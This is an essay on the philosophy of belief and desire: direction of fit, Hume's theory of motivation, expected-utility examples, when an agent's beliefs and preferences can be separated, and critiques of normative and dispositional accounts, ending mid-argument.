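# Separating beliefs, preferences and direction of fit in models of human agents

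## What are beliefs, preferences and directions of fit?

Philosophers, economists and psychologists commonly explain what a person does by her beliefs and desires. Her beliefs represent how things are, for example that it is raining or that the shop shuts at six. Her desires concern how she would like things to be. Neither explains much alone. Someone who wants milk may stay at home if she doesn't know where to find any, and someone who knows where the milk is won't go there for it if she doesn't want any. The desire and the belief together explain a trip to the shop. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, compares beliefs to a map that people use to reach destinations set by their desires. He defends this belief-desire model as common sense, and would make a "small bet" that at least half of people with no training in philosophy would roughly agree with it.

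A belief and a desire can have the same content, which is the state of affairs they are about. A person can believe that the window is shut, and she can also want it to be shut. Beliefs and desires differ in what has to change when they don't match the world. If she believes that the window is shut and then sees that it is open, she should change her mind. If she wants it shut, she can go on wanting that after seeing it open, and she may get up and close it. Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit. Belief has a mind-to-world direction and desire a world-to-mind direction, where the first word in each label names what has to change to fit the other.

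### The shopping list

The standard illustration comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a book on what it is to do something on purpose. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end, the two lists may have the same words in the same order.

Suppose the shopper's list and the detective's record both have "butter" on them, but the basket holds margarine. The shopper picked up the wrong packet, so he should go back and swap it. It would be absurd for him to change "butter" to "margarine" on his list instead. The detective should make exactly that change, because his mistake is in the record. It would be very odd for him to put butter in the basket to make his record true.

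The basket has to match the shopper's list whether his wife wrote it as an order or he wrote it to express his own intention. Anscombe adds the condition that the mismatch alone must constitute the mistake. If the shop has run out of butter, or his wife meant margarine and wrote the wrong word, the fault may lie somewhere other than in what he bought. A list can also be fairly criticized as foolish if it is full of things he cannot afford, but that is different from saying that it fails to match what he bought.

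According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe was trying to explain the knowledge that people have of their own intentional actions, which she thought does not come from observation. She was not using the list to distinguish beliefs from desires, and she never used the phrase "direction of fit". Petersson credits the phrase to the philosopher John Searle, although J. L. Austin had already used it in 1953 for the contrast between fitting a name to an item and fitting an item to a name. Later philosophers applied the list to desire, which it fits imperfectly. A man who intends to buy butter and comes home with margarine has made a mistake, but a man who would merely like there to be butter in the house has made no mistake if there is none, and a neighbour can satisfy his desire by bringing some round. The example still supports the narrower point that the absence of butter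 shows a belief that there is butter to be false, but does not show a similar error in a desire for butter.

Direction of fit is also distinct from direction of causation. Petersson points out that experience of the world affects both beliefs and desires, and that both help determine what a person does. The smell of bread can cause a desire as easily as a belief. "Direction of fit" is a metaphor, and philosophers disagree about whether it describes what should change when a mental state and the world don't match, or what usually does change.

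### Two claims from Hume

The distinction between describing and prescribing recalls the gap between "is" and "ought". In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morals switch from "is" to "ought" without explaining how the new relation could follow from the old. Suppose a café shuts at four and a woman's friend is waiting for her inside. Nothing follows about what she ought to do until someone adds a different sort of premise, such as that people ought to keep their appointments. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, Hume means that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that this reading is disputed. On a rival reading, he means only that people could not first discover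 virtue and vice by reasoning without some feeling of approval or disapproval. Supporters of this reading note that Hume himself often draws moral conclusions from facts about how a character trait affects observers.

The modern Humean theory of motivation holds that belief alone does not motivate action, which also requires a desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reasoning can tell us what causes what, but that this knowledge does not move us if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of an antibiotic. A person can believe that the drug will cure a certain infection without being moved one way or the other. She will take it if she also believes that she has the infection and either wants to be cured or judges that she ought to treat it for her own good. A Humean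 holds that this judgement will lead her to take the drug only if she also has a relevant desire. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, T. M. Scanlon and other opponents hold that moral belief, at least, can motivate without a prior desire, either directly or by producing a new desire that then motivates the person.

Critics also suspect the theory of being empty. If "desire" just means whatever state combines with a belief to produce an action, then every action involves a desire by definition. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, answers that desire has other features besides motivating action. People enjoy learning that something they desire has become more likely, and desire directs their attention. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table. With these features included, the theory could turn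 out to be false, so it is not empty. Sinhababu claims it only for human beings, not for every conceivable agent. His second thesis is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises.

The is–ought gap concerns whether one sentence follows from another, while the theory of motivation concerns what moves a person to act. People understandably run the two together, because the section in which Hume closes with the "is" and "ought" passage relies on his earlier claim about motives. He argues there that morals move people to act, that reason alone cannot, and that morals therefore do not come from reason alone. But a philosopher can accept the logical gap and still think that a woman who believes she ought to keep a promise needs no further desire to start keeping it. Another could think that the facts settle what people ought to do, and that a person might know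 all those facts and still not act, because they bear on nothing she wants.

The word "ought" does not fix the direction of fit either. Some philosophers deny that moral judgements are beliefs, but if someone's judgement that she ought to visit her aunt is a belief, she should give it up if it is false. Wanting to visit her aunt is a different state, and many people have believed they ought to make such a visit without much wanting to.

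### Credence, utility and the mark of role

Beliefs and desires both vary in strength. A credence is the strength of a belief, written as a probability P between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A person who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A desire can be for a single outcome, whereas a preference compares outcomes. Someone who wants both tea and coffee prefers the one she wants more. Utility, written u, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not, because they determine which risks she will take.

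Sinhababu says that a person's motivation to act grows with the strength of her desire and with the probability, by her own lights, that the act will bring about what she desires. Expected utility theory gives that thought an exact form. For each way the world might be, multiply the credence in it by the utility of what the act would lead to there, then add up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

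According to the theory, an agent should choose an act for which this sum is highest. The theory is about how people should choose, not how they actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of this kind, but lists challenges from infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. None of these problems arises in the small example below.

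A model of a person along these lines has three components: her beliefs, her preferences, and a mark of role, which settles whether her representation of each state of affairs describes the world or prescribes for it. The mark works like the headings "to buy" and "bought" on the two sheets of paper in the town. Without the headings, nobody could tell from the words alone which sheet to correct. The mark is not a further kind of mental state, so it is consistent with Petersson's insistence that motivation has no third element on a par with belief and desire. In the formula, the letters P and u are the marks. Evidence about a state should change its number under P but need not change its number under u.

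Hume would not have needed such a mark, because he held that a passion represents nothing. He wrote that his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. If desires had no content, nobody could mistake one for a description. The modern model departs from Hume by giving desires the same kind of content as beliefs, so the modeller has to specify which role a given content plays.

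### Two walkers and a café

A walker wants coffee and comes to a side street. Down it is a near café, which may or may not be open. Further along the main road is a far café, which she knows is open. She has time to try only one. The near café is worth 8 to her if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The far one is worth 5, with the tedium of the longer walk already taken off. Write P for her credence that the near café is open. Then:

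EU(near) = P × 8 + (1 − P) × 0 = 8P

EU(far) = 5

She walks on if 8P is less than 5, which means her credence is below 0.625. This threshold is a ratio of two differences in utility, (5 − 0) / (8 − 0), so it does not depend on the choice of scale. If we double every utility and add 3, the outcomes are worth 19, 13 and 3, and the threshold is (13 − 3) / (19 − 3) = 10/16, which is still 0.625.

Suppose her credence is 0.5. The near café then has an expected utility of 4, so she chooses the far one, although she would much rather have her coffee at the near one. An observer who inferred from her choice that she prefers the far café would have her preferences backwards.

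A second walker comes to the same corner. He is sure that the near café is open, so his credence is 1, but he values it at only 4. The far café is worth 5 to him too, so he also walks on. The near café has the same expected utility for both walkers, 0.5 × 8 for her and 1 × 4 for him. Their choices differ once a change affects only credences or only values. In the table, the phone call and the price cut are separate changes, each starting from the original situation. The price cut adds 1.5 to the value of an open near café for both walkers and is no evidence about whether it is open today.

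| | First walker | Second walker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence that the near café is open | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility of the near café if open | 8 | 4 |
| Expected utility of trying it (far café: 5) | 4, walks on | 4, walks on |
| After a friend phones from inside the near café | 8, turns in | 4, walks on |
| After the price cut | 4.75, walks on | 5.5, turns in |

Bad news shows how beliefs and preferences differ in direction of fit. Suppose the first walker learns that the near café is closed. Her credence that it is open drops to 0, as it should, but her utility for coffee there stays at 8, and she is disappointed. She no longer wants to turn down the side street because she wanted that only as a means to the coffee. Hume gave a similar example, in which he may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but stops longing for it once somebody convinces him that it is not. He too loses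 only the desire for a means. Expected utility theory separates desires for means from desires for ends by attaching expected utilities to acts and utilities to outcomes, so new information can change how much the walker wants to take the side street without changing how much she wants coffee at the café.

An observer who saw only that both walkers passed the side street could not tell the doubtful one from the unimpressed one. For some models, there are proofs that even a complete record of a person's choices would not settle such a question.

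## Why describe an agent by separate beliefs and preferences?

To split an agent's state into beliefs and preferences that jointly produce her actions is to factorise it. Write b for her beliefs, with their credences, and u for her preferences, with their utilities. The claim that her state factorises then has four parts:

1. Her state is a pair (b, u), and any b could occur with any u.
2. Her action depends on that pair and nothing else: action = f(b, u).
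3. Evidence e changes her beliefs by a rule that does not consult her preferences: new b = g(b, e).
4. Evidence about the world leaves her basic preferences alone: new u = u.

The word "basic" excludes desires for a means to an end, such as the first café walker's wish to turn down the side street, which do change in response to the news.

An agent can break any one of these conditions while meeting the other three. Suppose that everyone who loves swimming in the sea is certain from birth that sharks are harmless, and everyone who hates it is certain that they are deadly. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, never changes a probability of 1, so no one can both love swimming in the sea and believe that sharks are deadly. This breaks the first condition. A man who has just changed jobs breaks the second if he walks to his old office out of habit, although he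 knows where the new one is and wants to get there. A mother breaks the third if she discounts a teacher's report about her son because she would hate it to be true. How often real people do this is a question for experiments. Someone breaks the fourth if watching a film about a slaughterhouse permanently puts him off sausages, even those he knows come from somewhere else.

The first condition concerns which combinations of beliefs and wants are possible, so it allows particular beliefs and wants to occur together regularly. According to the preprint *Direction of Fit*, Humeans accept that a person who comes to believe her building is on fire will immediately be motivated to get out and warn others, but they insist that a separate desire must also be present. An arsonist who wanted to watch the fire could have the same belief and stay.

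### A mechanism or a description?

The four conditions may describe a mechanism in which one part of the agent holds b and another holds u. A satnav, for example, stores the road map and the driver's destination separately, so correcting a road on the map does not change the destination. Or the conditions may be a description that an observer attributes to the agent because it fits what the agent does. An observer can say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold and wants it warmer without supposing that it has two stores inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

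Describing a system by beliefs and preferences commits the observer to very little. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, match any system that has inputs and outputs with an imaginary environment that also produces a hidden signal of success. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment, an observer may say that it believes it is in that environment and aims to succeed there. They prove that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. The observer can always say that a deterministic system believes it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. A vending machine, for example, would drop the chocolate bar because it believes it cannot succeed otherwise. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a reading is ever much use, but their framework cannot yet rank it below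 a better one. So the fact that some set of beliefs and wants fits a person's behaviour is no evidence that she stores the two separately.

Whether an agent meets the third condition can also depend on the description. McGregor and colleagues give an abstract decision problem that translates easily into everyday terms. A mother texts her daughter that dinner is cancelled, and all that matters is that the daughter gets the message at least once. There is a 0.9 chance that the text arrived and the daughter has gone to the cinema; otherwise she is waiting at the restaurant. The mother has time for one call. She should ring the restaurant, even though her daughter is probably at the cinema, because if her daughter is at the cinema, she already has the message.

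An observer could say that the mother is now certain that her daughter is at the restaurant and wants this call to reach her. To become certain, she would have to update as if she knew that the text had failed, which she doesn't. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the update depends on the goal. But the observer could also say that her credence that her daughter is at the cinema is 0.9, as the evidence warrants, and that only the first message to arrive counts toward her goal. Both descriptions predict the same call, but only the second satisfies the third condition.

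The observer has much less freedom if she already knows the agent's goals and can vary them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take a goal and the history so far and return an action. Suppose an observer wants to find out how likely such an agent thinks a lever is to open a door. She gives it the goal of pulling the lever a hundred times and seeing the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these alternatives. When k is small, a competent agent chooses "more than k". As she raises k, it switches to "at most k" at about the point where the two are equally likely. If it switches at 30, the chance that the lever opens the door is about 0.3.

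They prove that the error in such estimates is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true chance, n is the greatest number of sub-goals in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a proportion. With p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that only pursues goals for the very next step reveals nothing of the kind. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that act partly at random, provided that the latter succeed at more than half the best possible rate.

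This is much stronger than the vending-machine result, since the observer cannot choose which probabilities to attribute. The proof shows that the agent's rule for acting contains information about the world, but it does not establish a mechanism, because the agent might not keep that information in one place. The proof also assumes that goals are separate, since the observer supplies them as an input. It applies only to agents that do well in their actual environment, so it is of little help with people whose beliefs are false.

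### Economy

Suppose a person has ten beliefs and ten desires, and that each belief could combine with each desire to produce a different action. A list of his dispositions, of the form "when he believes this and wants that, he does such-and-such", would need up to a hundred entries. The factorised description needs twenty. If he then learns that the corner shop has closed, the list may need ten new entries and the factorised description needs one. (It is "up to" a hundred because many pairs do nothing. The news about the shop has no bearing on his desire to learn the piano.)

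The description is shorter only if f is a general rule, such as maximising expected utility, that also covers pairs nobody has yet observed. If f is itself a table with a line for every pair, f contains the hundred entries instead.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, raises a different difficulty, about the size of u. Everyday explanations mention coarse desires, such as the desire to drink some coffee. In decision theory, a preference attaches to a much more detailed outcome, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when the drinker is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. Five yes-or-no details like these give 2⁵ = 32 coffee outcomes to rank. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a mental state for each of these, even when they choose deliberately and for reasons. She sides with the economists who treat a preference as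 a redescription of what someone chooses or would choose, and she treats utilities and probabilities in the same way. On her view, we have to infer the coarse desires that explain behaviour from the pattern of preferences. That seems right about the long ranking, but a much shorter list could generate it. If each of the five details adds or subtracts a fixed amount, five numbers generate all 32 utilities.

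None of this shows much about mechanism. An ellipse describes a planet's path compactly, but there is no ellipse inside the planet. Better evidence would be that a person who learns one new fact acts on it at once across all her different wants, including in combinations she has never met before. When she hears that the corner shop has closed, she makes new plans for buying milk and stamps, and she tells the friend she was going to meet inside to wait somewhere else. If she only had a list of separate dispositions, each would have to change on its own, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all changed together.

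### Forecasting a car tax

The four conditions also imply that news should change b but not u, so anyone who knows a person's u can predict what she will do when she learns something new.

Econometricians rely on this separation when they forecast the effects of a policy. A reduced-form model summarises how people have behaved, whereas a structural model estimates what people want and then calculates what they would do under different conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual components of a structural model. The reward r(s, a) is what action a is worth to a person in situation s. The transition probability p(s′|s, a) is the chance that s′ comes next, and the discount factor β is the weight the person puts on rewards one period later. The reward and the discount factor correspond to u, and p corresponds to b, assuming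 people's expectations are right.

Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because that tax has changed little, past data contain almost nothing about how Danes would behave if it were low. In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) used nearly 39 million observations of Danish car ownership to estimate what households want from cars, and then simulated other tax rates. They found that Denmark could raise more revenue by lowering the tax on new cars. According to their co-author Munk-Nielsen, lowering the car tax while raising the fuel tax would increase welfare, revenue and car ownership, and reduce driving and CO₂ emissions.

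An earlier, simpler version, *Equilibrium trade in automobile markets* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2019), shows more clearly how such a forecast works. A household gets a certain utility from owning a car of a given type and age, and loses μ units of utility for each krone it spends, where μ measures how much money matters to it. The tax on new cars affects only how many kroner the household spends. Halving the tax cuts the price of a small new car from about 183,000 to 138,000 kroner. The modellers enter the new price, keep the utilities and μ as they were, and recalculate every household's best plan. They then look for the used-car prices at which buyers and sellers match. In the simulation, Danes scrap small cars after 11 years instead of 13, and large ones after 17 instead of 21.

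The two versions give different results for emissions. In the 2019 simulation, the government halves the tax on new cars and raises the fuel tax from 100 to 112 per cent, which keeps its revenue the same. Driving per person then rises by about 16 per cent, and CO₂ from cars rises from 2.65 to 3.20 tonnes per person a year, mostly because households that had no car now buy one and because buyers shift to heavier cars. The reforms may differ in size, and Gillingham and colleagues said they had only crudely calibrated the 2019 model, which had two types of household and two types of car, so this is not a clean test of the later study. But it does show that separating preferences from prices does not guarantee that the preferences are right. The forecast also depends on other assumptions, such as the 2019 model's assumption that the pre-tax price of new cars is fixed on the world market. Both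 results come from simulations, not from observations after a reform.

The forecast also needs the fourth condition. If people come to want large cars more because almost everyone gets one, the old u no longer applies. Rawat and Rust also note that a reduced-form model can make some forecasts when a policy has varied enough in the past. If Denmark had changed its tax every few years, an economist could have predicted sales without knowing what people wanted, but she still couldn't have said whether the change left them better off.

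To predict how Danish car buyers will respond to a new tax, a model only has to attribute preferences to them that stay the same when prices change. That rules out the vending-machine reading, which repeats what Danes did under the old tax and can't predict what they will do under a new one. It doesn't require beliefs and preferences to be stored separately in a buyer's head. But even economists who take preferences to be nothing more than choices need to include beliefs in the model. Thoma points out that they have to describe the options in a way that is consistent with what the chooser believes about them. Otherwise, the model will treat someone as inconsistent when she hears some news and chooses differently.

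### Help and criticism

A person who wants to help has to know whether to address someone's beliefs or their preferences. Telling the first café walker that the near café is open helps her, but the second already knows that and would need a discount.

This supports the mechanism reading a little more than economy does, because the walkers respond differently to the same phone call however the observer describes them. The support is still weak, since how each person would respond is one of their dispositions, and a long enough list of dispositions would include the difference.

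To criticise what someone does effectively, we need to know which beliefs and preferences led to it. Suppose two men each give a neighbour's dog a bar of dark chocolate. One thinks it is a harmless treat and the other wants the dog dead. A vet's leaflet about chocolate poisoning would horrify the first man, and he would stop. The same leaflet would only reassure the second man that his plan will work. Somebody would have to persuade him that the dog's life matters or, failing that, put up a fence to keep him away from it.

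The faults are not always easy to separate. The first man could have looked up whether chocolate is bad for dogs, and he might have done so if he had cared more about this dog. The fault therefore lies partly in his preferences as well as in his false belief.

Thoma describes the traditional view of everyday explanation, on which a belief and a desire are both the causes of an action and the reasons for it. Blame depends on the causes. If "he meant it kindly" and "he meant to kill it" both fit everything that a man did, the neighbour can't blame him on the second description just because it is shorter. She has to suppose that one of the two states actually moved him. Criticism, unlike forecasting, therefore presupposes that the separation between belief and desire is in some form a fact about the person. Someone who accepts only the attribution reading has to explain what she is doing when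 she blames people. The fact that people blame one another isn't evidence that the presupposition is true, since the practice could rest on a mistaken psychology.

### When does a mark of "is" or "ought" add anything?

If an agent keeps b and u in separate stores, a third component that marks each entry as a belief or a preference is redundant, because the entry's store already shows which it is. For example, a restaurant kitchen might have one whiteboard for what is in the fridge and another for what to order. "12 trout" means that there are twelve trout if it is on the first board and is an instruction to buy them if it is on the second, so nobody needs to write "is" or "ought" beside it.

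If the kitchen has only one board, "12 trout" could mean that there are 12 trout or that there should be 12, so each entry needs a mark to show which. In the same way, an agent's state can be a single set of triples (content, strength, role), where the role is "is" or "ought". The "is" entries give the beliefs b and the "ought" entries give the preferences u, so this set contains the same information as two separate stores. A modeller who uses two stores doesn't need the mark, because the store an entry is in already shows its role.

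You can't always tell from the numbers alone whether they are probabilities or utilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must add up to 1. Utilities don't have to, but their scale is arbitrary, so someone could choose one on which they do. If a board shows 0.7 beside "window shut" and 0.3 beside "window open", with no mark to indicate which kind of number these are, it might record a belief that the window is probably shut or a preference for having it shut.

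The online essay *direction of fit* treats beliefs and desires as one type of thing, since both describe ways the world could be. Its example is a robot designed to shake hands. The robot has an expectation of what a handshake is like and a single setting for how far it revises that expectation when it meets a real hand. At a low setting the robot sticks to its expectation and gives a forceful handshake, while at a high setting it adapts completely and its grip is weak. The setting is a third component alongside beliefs and desires, because nothing else in the robot determines whether its expectation works as a description or as a demand.

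The robot is not factorised, though, because once it has fully revised its expectation to match a limp hand, it has no record of the firm handshake it originally expected. A woman who finds the window open and wants it shut needs two entries about the window, one marked "is" and one marked "ought", and she must be able to change the first without losing the second. A shared format for beliefs and preferences therefore needs a mark on each entry rather than a single setting for the whole agent.

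Whether people use one board or two is an empirical question, and the kind of mistake they make might be evidence. Someone lying in bed may clearly picture the locked front door but be unsure whether she locked it or only meant to. We would expect this if she had kept the content and lost the mark. But it could also happen with two boards, if she remembered the entry and forgot which board it came from.

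## What exactly is the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire?

When the kitchen's whiteboard entry is "12 trout" and the fridge holds nine, the entry has to change if it is marked "is", and what's in the fridge has to change if it is marked "ought". But "has to" could mean that the cook should correct an "is" entry, that cooks generally do correct such entries, or that this cook intends to keep hers correct. Philosophers have based accounts of belief and desire on each of these readings.

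### What should change

Mark Platts gave the best-known normative version in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He wrote that beliefs "should be changed to fit with the world, not vice versa", and that the world, "crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". He was setting out a distinction he had found in Anscombe, and Sobel and Copp (2001) point out in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that he did not endorse it. John Searle's 1983 version is about where the fault lies. When someone's belief is false, the fault is in the belief. She can put things right by changing her mind, which she can't do by dropping an unfulfilled desire.

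Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, calls these "no theory" theories, because neither Platts nor Searle explains what kind of "should" or "fault" he means. Platts's word "crudely" hides a difficulty. If a man wants to murder a stranger out of curiosity, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit his desire. If "should" only means that he has a reason to bring about what he wants, then every desire would give a person decisive reason to satisfy it. Frost notes that even philosophers who think that reasons come from desires would want to qualify that claim.

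A more cautious version holds only that people ought to give up false beliefs and need not give up unfulfilled desires. This avoids the murderer objection but doesn't explain what a desire is. Someone who idly imagines a flood in the high street need not stop because the street is dry, yet he doesn't want a flood. A normative account therefore has to add something positive about desire, as Nick Zangwill's (1998) does. On his view, a state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would make it rational, and a desire that p only if it would by itself make it rational to intend to bring p about.

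The claim about beliefs needs refining too, because people should not drop a belief whenever things look otherwise. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives the example of straight lines that look curved because there are curves behind them. Someone who has measured the lines should still believe they are straight. Law suggests that people should give up a belief only when a contrary perception is accurate, or when they have no independent reason to doubt it. He says this is just the familiar idea that we should proportion our beliefs to the evidence.

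Bayes' rule shows how the same appearance can count for a lot or for nothing. Sobel and Copp mention the puddles that drivers seem to see ahead of them on a hot, dry road. Suppose that a driver and the child in the back seat both start with a credence of 0.01 that the road ahead is wet, and that both think a wet road would look wet nine times out of ten. The driver knows that on a day like this a dry road looks wet just as often. The child thinks that a dry road looks wet one time in a hundred. After they see the shimmer, their credences should be:

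Driver: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.01

Child: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

The driver should not change her mind at all, but the child should now think the road is about as likely to be wet as dry.

Desires are not answerable to evidence in this way. Law says that what a person ought to desire is a prudential and moral matter. Whether someone ought to want a slice of cake, for example, depends on whether it would be good for her and whether it belongs to somebody else. The norms for belief, by contrast, are epistemic, meaning they concern evidence and truth.

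There can also be prudential reasons to hold a belief. If someone offered Law's reader a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and he managed to believe it, he would have an epistemic reason to give up the belief and a prudential reason to keep it. So the normative analysis has to specify that false beliefs ought, by epistemic standards, to be given up. Law argues that the two directions of fit then involve different kinds of "ought", which leaves open whether a single state could have both directions.

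Sobel and Copp think that norms cannot explain the difference. A rule that people should believe p only if p is so, but may desire p even if it isn't, presupposes that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied. But a true belief and a satisfied desire both have a content that matches the world, and "direction of fit" was supposed to explain why only the belief's match counts as truth. They also object that the normative analysis gets the order of explanation backwards. Something about beliefs must explain why they ought to track the world, just as what sets murder apart from other killings explains why it is wrong.

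A defender might compare a belief to a debt. To owe someone money is to be obliged to pay it, so the obligation isn't a consequence of some further fact about the debt. Sobel and Copp could answer that a loan explains why the obligation exists, and that a theory of belief should say what corresponds to the loan. That demand for explanation seems right. But we can find out who is in debt by finding out who has to pay, and the norms could help us tell beliefs from desires in the same way, even if they don't explain what beliefs are.

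### What tends to change

On Michael Smith's analysis, in a 1987 article and *The Moral Problem* (1994), a belief that p tends to "go out of existence" when the person has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes her to bring it about that p. Seeing an open window, for example, tends to end a belief that it is shut but not a desire to have it shut. The analysis doesn't use the word "ought". According to Law, Smith avoids the word because he wants to use belief and desire to analyse judgements about what people ought to do, and his analysis would otherwise be circular.

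Sobel and Copp offer counterexamples to Smith's definition. Fred is sure that it won't rain, even though he sees black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, although she grants that the evil in the world makes it look otherwise. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could change his mind. If Smith's definition were right, we would apparently have to say that Fred only wishes for a dry day and that Jim doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Law adds the delusions of psychiatric patients and the belief that one is about to fall from a high place, which can persist while one sees how solid the floor is.

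Smith's obvious reply is that he wrote "tends". Law considers two readings of this word. If it meant only that most beliefs go away when the evidence is against them, Smith wouldn't have told us what makes the ones that persist beliefs. So it must mean that every belief is disposed to do so, even if something sometimes prevents it. Sugar, similarly, is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with sugar.

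Law thinks some beliefs lack even this hidden tendency. He imagines drawing the Müller-Lyer illusion for his students. He draws two parallel lines, checks with a metre stick that they are equal in length, and adds the angled strokes at the ends. The lines now look unequal to him, but he still believes they are equal, and he sees no reason to think this belief has any tendency to give way. Sobel and Copp say the same about the experienced driver, who has no tendency to think the road is wet.

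These examples are weaker than Fred's. We can check that undissolved sugar is soluble by putting it in fresh water, and we can check Law's belief in a similar way. If he had judged the lines equal by eye, and never measured them or heard of the illusion, he probably would have changed his mind when they came to look unequal. This suggests that his belief does tend to give way, but his measurement blocks the tendency. We have no such check for Jim's belief about 2 + 2. If we say it has a tendency to give way that never shows under any conditions, we are no longer describing how the belief behaves. Fred's case would be a problem if he kept his belief through any amount of evidence, including the rain on his head.

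Desires can also fade when Smith's account says they should endure. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but whenever they start to lose, she stops wanting them to win and picks another team. One could say that she really wants to support the winners. But Sobel and Copp reply that she can only satisfy that desire by wanting a particular team to win, and she loses this second desire whenever the team starts to lose.

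To deal with certain other difficult desires, Smith suggests that a desire for p may show itself in a willingness to buy tickets for a lottery with p as the prize. Sobel and Copp doubt that this would help with Sue. She wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a proper contest, and no lottery can award that, because a win handed to the team by the organisers wouldn't be what she wanted.

Law's example of a fading desire, an adaptive preference, has more practical importance. Such a preference changes to suit what a person can get. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen, as quoted by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, on how people in India rated their own health. The women typically gave better ratings than the men, although they were no healthier by outside assessment. Sen suggested that the women were content with fairly poor health because they knew they had less access to health care than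 the men did. Law concludes that they had stopped wanting good health care because they knew they wouldn't get it.

If so, their preferences broke the fourth condition for factorisation, that news about the world doesn't change basic preferences. But the ratings aren't enough to show that their preferences changed. Someone who rates her health is describing how things are, so the ratings might reflect a difference in belief. A woman who compares herself with neighbours who are just as tired may sincerely say that her health is good, and still go to a free clinic if one opens nearby. Showing that she had lost the desire for care would require finding out whether she wanted it once she could have it.

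Smith gives belief one disposition, to disappear on a contrary perception, and desire two, to persist on such a perception and to move the person to act. Frost objects that these are not two opposite directions, and that Smith could add further dispositions to either side as he pleased. Frost points out that Smith more or less accepts this in a footnote, where he recommends talking about whole packages of dispositions. That makes Smith's view looser but also much harder to refute. If a belief is a state with most of a long list of dispositions, then Fred's confidence about the weather can be a belief even though it hardly responds to the clouds, because he will still leave his umbrella at home and tell his friends to do the same.

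David Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2000) gives another descriptive account, in which a belief is caused by what it represents, whereas a choice causes what it represents. Frost objects that believing a relationship isn't working can help to end it, and that next week's weather can't cause today's belief about it. In Velleman's fuller explanation, mental mechanisms that track the truth regulate our beliefs. This is more plausible, but it compares how a belief is regulated with what a choice brings about, and these are not opposites.

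### Does "perception" already mean belief?

Smith's account needs a second mental state because facts alone don't change a belief. If someone believes a window is shut, the fact that it is open doesn't affect her belief until she registers it. Sobel and Copp ask what kind of state this second one is, and they argue that no answer will make Smith's account work.

Someone who perceives that a road is wet also believes that it is wet, so an analysis that used "perceiving that not p" would explain belief in terms of belief. Smith's 1994 wording, "a perception with the content that not p", avoids this problem, because a person can have such a perception and think it an illusion. (The philosopher Danielle Bromwich quotes him using the shorter phrase "a perception that not p", which doesn't avoid it.) But Smith's more careful wording also covers the driver who sees puddles, and she won't give up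 her belief because of a perception she takes for an illusion.

Talking about perceiving things instead of facts doesn't help either. Oedipus can see his mother come into the room and still believe that she isn't there, because he doesn't know that the woman is his mother. Smith could say that the person has to treat her perception as evidence that not p, but Sobel and Copp argue that this is circular too, because judging that something is evidence means having a belief about it.

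The most interesting proposal they consider is to say nothing about what the new state is, except that its content is that not p, and see what happens to the old one:

| Old state | New state is a belief that not p | New state is a desire that not p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that p | The belief tends to go | The belief stays |
| Desire that p | The desire stays | The desire may well stay |

If beliefs and desires were the only mental states, we could define beliefs, without using the concept of belief, as the states that another state with the opposite content can drive out. But people also have intentions, hopes and fears. If someone intends to visit Paris, a new desire not to go will tend to drive out her intention. If she wants to see Paris and becomes settled and satisfied with not having seen it, her desire will tend to disappear. So the test wrongly counts some intentions and desires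 as beliefs.

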